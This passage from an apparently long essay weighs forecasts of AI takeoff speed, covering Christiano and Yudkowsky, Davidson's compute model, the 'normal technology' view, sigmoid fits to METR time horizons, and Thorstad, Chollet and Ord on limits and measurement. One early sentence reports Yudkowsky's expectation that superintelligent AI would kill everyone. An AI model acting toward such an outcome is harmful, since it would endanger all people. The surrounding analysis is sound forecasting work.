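His most important example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same biological machinery, but they have had less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano had already replied in the essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run an economy, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. He argued that if general intelligence is very useful, engineers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so it will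 first appear in a weak form.

Yudkowsky found that plausible, but said it doesn't follow that years will pass between the weak form and a very strong one, because a company with an exciting result can give the same design a hundred times as much computing power. He took human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once. Christiano's reply weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't show how long the weak stage will last.

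They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yudkowsky said it broke the trend in Go performance despite containing little new technology. In a follow-up with Ajeya Cotra, published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess engines' quality over time.

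One could add that few people could make much money from better Go programs, so a single well-funded team had plenty of room to overtake everyone else. General-purpose AI now attracts huge budgets and several strong competitors, so a large, cheap improvement is less likely to go unnoticed for long.

In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky later suggested a more recent counterexample, citing reports that a system called EfficientZero could learn Atari video games from 100,000 frames. He thought this might refute Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, but he didn't know how many frames MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed. Without that number, we can't tell how large the jump was.

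Economic growth turned out to be an awkward measure of whether AI progress is gradual. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its trend until superintelligent AI killed everyone, partly because he thought institutions were slow. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get vaccines to patients any sooner. If he is right, the world could fail Christiano's test even if each AI system were only slightly better than the last, because a four-year doubling of output requires rapid adoption as well as gradual technical progress.

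### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) avoided part of this problem by measuring what AI could do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Automating the first 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion.

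He started with the distance between the two points. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. He had only weak evidence to go on:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would be a factor of 90,000.
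- A comparison of brain size with intelligence in people suggested a factor of only about 100.

Davidson then estimated how long it would take to cross the gap by adding up the growth rates of software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending on the largest training run. His simple version assumed that people still did all the research, and had effective compute growing about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. A more detailed simulation with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years. When Davidson added the work that AI would do along the way, the time fell to about five years.

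AI raises output long before it can do every task. If it automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. If AI labour then becomes almost unlimited, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x)³ times its old level, under Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks hold it back. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. He applied the same reasoning to research, so in his model progress keeps speeding up as more tasks are automated, with no single moment when the feedback begins.

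Davidson then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs:

| Time from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, general economy | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Model, AI research and development | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |
| Davidson's own view, general economy | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

The period for AI research is longer because it probably starts earlier, since research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Davidson also guessed that AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task would follow less than a year after the 100% point. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander agreed with him that "slow takeoff" was a bad name for this, because progress can be continuous and still frighteningly fast.

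None of this rebuts Yudkowsky's argument, because the model assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute. The model leaves out sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to use, so Davidson informally widened his personal range to allow for both.

Some of Davidson's inputs also look too low now. He assumed that software efficiency would at first double every 2.5 years, slower than the estimates given earlier. If effective compute grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year, as those estimates imply, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 2.7 to four years, even without help from AI. This update is rough because spending can't grow at its recent pace forever, but it points to a shorter takeoff than his starting figure of eight years. Davidson's later work, including the three feedback loops described earlier, focuses on feedback within AI development.

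### AI as normal technology

Organisations may take a long time to adopt AI, even for tasks it could readily automate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will cause most of the delay. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

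Narayanan gave the latest full statement of the view in July 2026, in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes four stages. Methods improve, companies turn them into products, early users work out how to use them, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering.

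His model for it is the electric factory. Owners first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and kept the old layout, which did not work well. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they reorganised factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

Narayanan's evidence about current AI concerns reliability. An AI agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A business could safely hand work over only to the first kind, and the benchmarks he examined don't distinguish the two. His team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability, such as whether an agent can detect its own failures. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

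Narayanan also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects in two-thirds of the time, which is 1.5 times the output. Davidson's minimum formula gives the same answer for x = 1/3. The two disagree about how soon x will rise, which Narayanan's figures can't settle because they describe the present.

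Narayanan said that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would lead automatically to superintelligence. A company that claims its AI "built its successor" might mean that the AI tried many small changes and kept those that worked, or it might be making the much bigger claim that AI had replaced the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. He expects self-improvement to help most with qualities that are easy to check, such as speed. Even a superintelligence trying to cure a disease would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

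A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI could bring changes on a scale they don't take seriously. Why people like the essay has no bearing on whether it is right. The point about superintelligence is harder to dismiss, because electricity could not redesign a factory or retrain its workers, and a sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work itself. AI companies can also use AI in their own research before hospitals or law firms reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the companies' revenue, but their progress could still accelerate.

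### Where the predictions differ

The growth rate of the world economy isn't enough to tell all these views apart. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden economic break because institutions adapt slowly, and Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until a catastrophe. If AI was capable but organisations spent another twenty years catching up with it, that would fit the normal-technology view and hardly any of the others. If a single laboratory got far ahead of everyone else while the economy still looked ordinary, that would fit Yudkowsky's view.

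Christiano's test requires output to grow by an average of 19% a year for about four years before it first doubles in a single year. Hanson's growth modes don't require this intermediate stage. They imply that the economy would shift within about five years to a new steady doubling time of weeks or months, with many firms sharing in the growth.

Davidson's model could be right about AI and still fail both economic tests, because it concerns tasks that AI could readily automate. Its median forecast is that AI will go from being able to automate 20% of these tasks to all of them in about three years, and that much of AI research will be automated before then. If AI stayed near 20% for 15 years, that would be strong evidence against Davidson's model, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

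## The case that growth will slow or level off

Gradual growth can continue for a very long time. Some critics of AI forecasts expect something that AI capability depends on to run short, which would slow or stop its growth.

### Growth under limits

In an epidemic, cases multiply while almost everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease. Growth slows as such people become scarce, and it stops when nobody is left to infect. Technologies can follow a similar path. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Alexander attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The last topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

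AI progress must slow eventually because nothing grows forever in a finite world, but we can't infer from this when it will slow or how capable AI will be when it levels off. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the slowdown by only about ten doublings, or 40 months. The difference in capability matters much more than the delay, because AI might be able to finish a day's work at the lower ceiling and about four years' work at the higher one.

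A series of S-curves can also look like an exponential. Alberto, in *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic*, scorns the industry's faith in exponentials but grants that a new S-curve can take over as an old one flattens. Anyone who predicts a plateau for the whole field therefore has to explain both why current methods will stop producing gains and why researchers will stop finding new ones.

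### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the bend might already have begun. They took METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the timing and steepness. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but the inflection point of that curve was far in the future.

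Ge and colleagues measure error in a way that gives recent models most of the influence on the fitted curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimise the squared error in the horizon itself. A curve that makes GPT-2's two-second horizon 100 times too long is off by 3.3 minutes, but a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes and counts 13 times as much after squaring. On this measure, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR's curve minimises a different error. They also acknowledge that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

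They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers what a model learns from more data and greater size. The reasoning part is zero unless developers have trained the model to work through a problem step by step before answering, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid. The fit put the base part's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part's in June 2026. On this account, gains from data and size were already slowing when developers added reasoning, which kept the overall curve rising.

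The paper includes a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. With three sigmoids, the percentage growth rate starts at about 3 (in the theorem's units), falls towards 2 and then 1 as successive sigmoids flatten, and ends at zero. But METR's trend became steeper after 2023. The fitted model can accommodate this because reasoning switches on suddenly, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

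Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to the part about reasoning. Epoch compared curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Reasoning models seemed to be responsible. If reasoning was a one-time addition, the extra growth might fade once developers have fully exploited it.

The single sigmoid failed as a forecast almost at once. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best models at this curve's inflection point, in mid-2025, had horizons of roughly two hours, so its ceiling was probably no more than about four hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, but the newest model it includes came out in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5,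 the longest measured by mid-January. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower end of METR's wide confidence interval was five hours.

The two-part model is harder to refute. Its reasoning part could at most double after June 2026, so if the base part had nearly levelled off, the horizon could do little more than double too. We can't tell from the available figures whether the horizon more than doubled, because METR's 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview in May is only a lower bound, and the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from different tasks.

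The data available in early 2026 could not rule out a plateau either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, fitted four types of curve to data on models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, and a faster-than-exponential curve reached it in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. Ge and colleagues likewise call continued exponential growth plausible and offer their own model as an alternative. The later conference version of their paper is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

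### Other plateaus that failed to arrive

Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and included a chart of the next model's score. Second place went to official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off even as they kept growing. Third place went to United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed the decline in birth rates about to slow in countries where they were falling steadily.

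These forecasts failed in much the same way as early predictions that oil production would peak. But Alexander picked them because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often plateau forecasts fail. Airspeed, one of his own examples, did level off.

He asks people who expect AI to level off soon either to present a model of what drives progress or to explain why they reject Lindy's law, the rule of thumb he uses for how long trends last. He illustrates it with a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect an eruption in the next hour if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but should think one quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

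Alexander's 22% chance of the trend ending within two years depends on dating it from 2019. But he also says that a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and both METR's and Epoch's series became steeper around the start of 2024. A two-year-old trend has a 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, chance of ending within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will then speed up or slow down, and the 2024 change was an acceleration. The rule is a reasonable answer to someone who is certain of an imminent plateau, but it doesn't justify confidence that growth will continue at its current pace.

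### Thorstad's objections to a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to the growth a singularity would need, which has to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, while in a model by Bostrom, intelligence grows that much in less than 18 months.

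He warns against projecting such growth from a rapid start. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad thinks that so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four more reasons to doubt it:

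- **Ideas get harder to find.** He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **One slow part delays the whole.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process runs only ten times faster.
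- **Growth uses physical resources.** Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors on the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

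Thorstad then argues that philosophers have not overcome these doubts. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, claiming that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's routes to rapid improvement plausible, such as giving an AI a whole library to learn from, but thinks they are unlikely to keep working through many rounds.

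The best reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find is that research can still accelerate progress if the amount of it grows fast enough. In the version of Solomonoff's model described earlier, growth still became infinite when each doubling took 1.5 times as much research as the last. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. But his examples from medicine and farming don't show whether AI could add researchers fast enough to make up for that.

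The claim that gains are linear depends on the scale used. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance measure that grows exponentially, and about a year after his paper appeared, METR published one, the time horizon. Like chess ratings, time horizons don't measure general intelligence.

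His argument is strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A few such jumps could be enough for machines to surpass people. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months, which doesn't require an endless series of jumps either.

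### Chollet on environments and the pace of science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, for example, would probably not survive for long. He thought people can solve hard problems mainly because civilisation supplies language, books, tools and colleagues, and that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

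News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* makes a similar argument with newer examples. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Chalmers imagined a being that did the project's thinking in one second, but it would still have had to wait for the plants.

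The obvious reply to Chollet is that AI systems already work inside human civilisation and can use its books and tools. Brains also matter, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics. Physical delays seriously constrain efforts to cure a disease, because experiments on living things take years. They constrain programming and mathematics less, and the News India Times article itself lists both among the fields with fast, clear feedback. AI research is mostly programming, though it also needs long training runs.

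Chollet also argues from the example of science, which he treats as a self-improving system. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which help scientists make more discoveries, yet he saw no explosion. The number of scientists and their funding had grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had been roughly linear. His explanation was that the problems get harder, more people take more effort to coordinate, and new scientists need a longer education.

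Even if Chollet's description of science is right, it doesn't show what AI would do. Suppose each step of progress takes 10% more work than the last. If each step also lets AI do 20% more work a month, the steps get faster, but if it adds only 5%, they get slower. In human science, a discovery does not directly produce more scientists. With AI it might, because a more efficient model can run more copies on the same chips. Copies also don't need years of education, as Thorstad partly acknowledges when he says that AI would be good at handling large amounts of knowledge. The problems would still get harder, and Chollet's evidence from science is relevant to that. His claim that progress has been linear is less secure, because it depends on how important one considers each discovery.

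### Language models as a limited method

Some researchers expect a plateau because they think the industry has chosen the wrong method. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, believes that human-level intelligence needs a system that learns how the world works, and that predicting words won't produce one. In September 2026, he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in 2022 that making models larger might already be near the point of diminishing returns.

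*Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be a Dead End* (Ephektikoi, 2026), an opinion piece written with AI assistance, summarises the technical case. It argues that large language models will always make some errors because they work from probabilities, and that falling error rates may be approaching a floor above zero.

A floor on a model's error rate could turn an exponential curve into an S-curve. If the model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ.

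| Steps done correctly | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Ge and colleagues, citing work by Sinha and others, note that small gains in accuracy multiply the length of task a model can complete. But if the error rate could never fall below 0.01% per step, a model would fail more than half the time on tasks longer than about 6,900 steps.

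The argument's weak point is its assumption that one mistake ruins the task. People make mistakes far more often than once in 10,000 steps and still finish long projects, because they check their work. A model that runs its own program and reads the error message can do the same. Ephektikoi replies that people notice their errors and change how they work, and that optimists haven't shown that the floor on models' error rate is as low as a good professional's error rate. But sceptics haven't shown that it is higher.

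Results since 2022 are evidence against an early plateau. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at four minutes. Three years later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was about 180 times as long. In 2026 OpenAI also announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If that claim is confirmed, the result will be hard to explain as recombined old text.

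Defenders of the limited-method view can answer that the method has changed. Recent systems are trained to reason and can use software tools, so they do much more than continue a text. Marcus would then be right about size alone, but any forecast based on his claim would be weaker, since developers can keep adding to the method. Stanford's hundred-year study of AI also found that scaling was hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, November 2026).

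### Ord's slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects slower growth because developers are using up cheap ways to increase compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the error. Under the Chinchilla law given earlier, halving the error takes about a hundred times as much compute, partly because the figure includes only the error that training can remove.

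Reasoning models offered a way around this. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right, and then give them longer to think about each question. Both methods used little compute at first. If the initial training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

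In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord (2026) thought in February that both of those tenfold increases were still available. He therefore expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The gains from longer thinking may run out sooner. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to extra thinking time, a gain that developers can't repeat until they have many more chips.

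Additional chips will be harder to get than in recent years. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This was possible partly because factories that already made graphics chips for video games could switch to AI chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors will want to see returns from one before paying for the next. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If it starts at fivefold a year, growth would fall to roughly 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

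*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would still be fast. Even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4, for a combined 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. Effective compute now grows 10- to 30-fold a year, on the figures given earlier. If time horizons kept pace with effective compute, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to between six and ten months, a marked slowdown but far from a plateau.

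That reply assumes that algorithms will improve as fast as before. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve more slowly when compute for experiments grows more slowly. Some methods also help more at larger scales, so without larger training runs their benefits would stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this second effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress over a few months at a time, during which scale changes little, so most of the gains they record don't depend on growth in scale. He asks the companies to publish data that would test this.

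Epoch's index and the supply of computing both kept rising during 2026, with little sign of a slowdown. This is slight evidence against Ord's expectation for 2026, but it doesn't test his forecast for 2027. He also said he would not be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising, partly because developers were spending more on thinking time.

Ord adds that reinforcement learning works only where a computer can check the answers, so growth could slow in other kinds of work while test scores still rise. Naam reports such a gap. For AI research tasks completed with 80% success, he finds that horizons inferred from test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, but Naam thinks the gap is widening.

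## Whether intelligence can be plotted on one scale

The 33-fold gap Naam reports between two measures of similar systems raises the question of what a capability curve plots. Ord identifies two problems with giving intelligence a number. People may disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent. Even if they agree on the ranking, they have to decide how far apart the systems are, a problem he thinks far fewer people have noticed.

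### Ranking the systems

Suppose one model scores 90% on programming and 50% on interpreting images, and another scores 70% and 80%. With equal weights, the second model leads 75 to 70. If programming counts three times as much as images, the first leads 80 to 72.5. People who need different kinds of work done can reasonably choose different weights, and further testing won't show which weights are correct.

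This is less of a problem when comparing people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares this pattern to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to call some people fitter than others. But even the fittest person can't survive on Venus. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is general in the same limited way, and that any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks.

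AI models show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), concede that a single number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. It still predicted results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors were partly systematic. On one image benchmark, for example, Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. One number is therefore a reasonable summary of the models they studied, but it might describe a more specialised system badly.

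### From a ranking to a number

Chess avoids the ranking problem because players can settle who is better by playing. The usual scale is the Elo rating, which Ord explains is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 100 points means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1.

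Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, its results are:

| Year | Elo points gained | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning flattens out below 100%. A report on the same games could accurately describe steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau, depending on which measure it used.

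The same choice arises for AI in general, since the ECI has risen in roughly straight lines while time horizons have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, which is convenient for their equations. If the index rises by 15 points a year, capability by that definition multiplies by about 3.3 million a year. The index provides no basis for preferring its points to their exponential, though nobody would conclude that AI becomes three million times as intelligent every year.

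Ho and colleagues suggest measuring capability by the gaps between familiar models. On their scale, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. This makes the unit easier to picture, but they admit it is hard to say what a system two such jumps ahead of today's best could do.

### What a change of scale preserves

Ord asks which features of a growth curve would remain if a measure A were replaced by its logarithm, B. Exponential growth would not, because B grows linearly when A grows exponentially. Superexponential growth may not either. In his earlier example, A's monthly growth rate rises steadily, so after t months A is roughly e^(0.05t²) and B is roughly 0.05t². B's monthly growth rate is then about 2/t, which falls from 20% at month 10 to 10% at month 20.

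Singular growth does survive. Take the curve A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1:

| t | A | B = log A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

B rises far more slowly, but it too passes every finite level before t = 1, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Similarly, in Moravec's equations from 1999, knowledge W is the logarithm of computer speed V, and both become infinite on the same date.

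Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If growth is singular on one measure, it is singular at the same time on any similar measure. Singular growth therefore depends less on the choice of scale than exponential growth does. But it is also harder to confirm, because it depends on the curve's whole future course, and slow growth over one stretch can be offset by faster growth later. Ord concludes that no finite set of measurements can show whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about the equation.

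Researchers who assume the basic growth equation, dA/dt = k × A^p, can estimate p from finite data, but its value also depends on the scale used to measure A. Replacing A with B = A² changes a p of 2 to 1.5 and a p of 0.5 to 0.75, while a p of exactly 1 stays the same. Squaring the measure therefore changes the estimate without moving it across the line between slowing and accelerating growth, although taking the logarithm can move it across.

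### When infinity means 100%

Two measures of the same system need not be similar in Ord's sense. He gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which engineers call the mean time between failures. Suppose a system does one task an hour, and its success rate starts at 90% and rises by two percentage points a month:

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average hours between failures |
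|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The time between failures, M, follows dM/dt = 0.02 × M², which is the basic growth equation with p = 2. A plot of M alone would show the same curve that several models of self-improving AI predict, even though no AI in the example has helped to improve itself. The system has just stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Few real systems ever reach 100%, but reaching it isn't paradoxical.

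Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", which arose from the way Schwarzschild had measured positions and disappeared when they used better coordinates. The singularity at the black hole's centre is "essential", because no change of coordinates removes it. The infinity in the last row of the table is a coordinate singularity, because the success rate has an ordinary value at that same moment.

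METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. With the success curve from the earlier example, a system with a 100-hour horizon completes 98.1% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 10,000-hour horizon completes 99.96%. An infinite horizon would mean the system completed every task of the kinds METR tests, however long. Ord points out that such a system might still be bad at learning on the job or at creative work. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kinds with far less computing power. Two systems with infinite horizons could therefore differ greatly in intelligence.

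A horizon that curves upward towards a particular date is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord adds that singular growth requires the time taken by each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. The horizon measures how long a task is, not how fast AI works, so he thinks a rising horizon is unlikely to shorten those rounds rapidly.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet objects more fundamentally to plotting test scores, because he thinks skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, and what its makers learned was useful for little except similar board games.

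*On the Measure of Intelligence* describes two ways developers can give a system skill at a task. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did, or supply huge amounts of practice. OpenAI trained its system Five on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against Five, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

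Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills across some range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar job. One reaches 80% accuracy after 100 hours of practice, and the other reaches 90% after 10,000 hours. The second system would have the higher benchmark average, but the first is probably more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He would also want to know how different the final test was from the practice.

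On this view, much of the growth described in earlier sections might not be growth in intelligence. If a company trains the same kind of model on ten times as much data, the model's scores will rise even if it learns no more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence, because it measures the compute needed to reach a given result. But researchers usually measure it on tasks that developers know in advance, so it doesn't capture the ability to handle new ones.

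Chollet says his definition of intelligence is not the only valid one. It is also hard to apply, because it requires an estimate of what each system already knows. That is difficult to estimate for a person and perhaps harder for a model trained on much of the internet. Skill also matters, however much training it took. A machine that designs better chips than any engineer, for example, will affect the chip industry. The ability to learn matters more in research, where the next problem may be unlike any in the training data.

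### Narrow and broad capability

A scale could also be based on usefulness, but different uses require different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capability, which feeds back into AI research, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output.

Algorithmic progress that speeds itself up also accelerates broad capability only if better algorithms keep raising capability by enough. Suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, while the resulting gains in broad capability are 20%, 10%, 5% and so on. Broad capability then grows by a steady rate of about 1.7% a month while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after two years, but by then broad capability has risen by only about 46%. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, so a singularity in one does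 not produce a singularity in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. Broad capability may also depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at everything, because current training methods work much less well when no program can judge the results.

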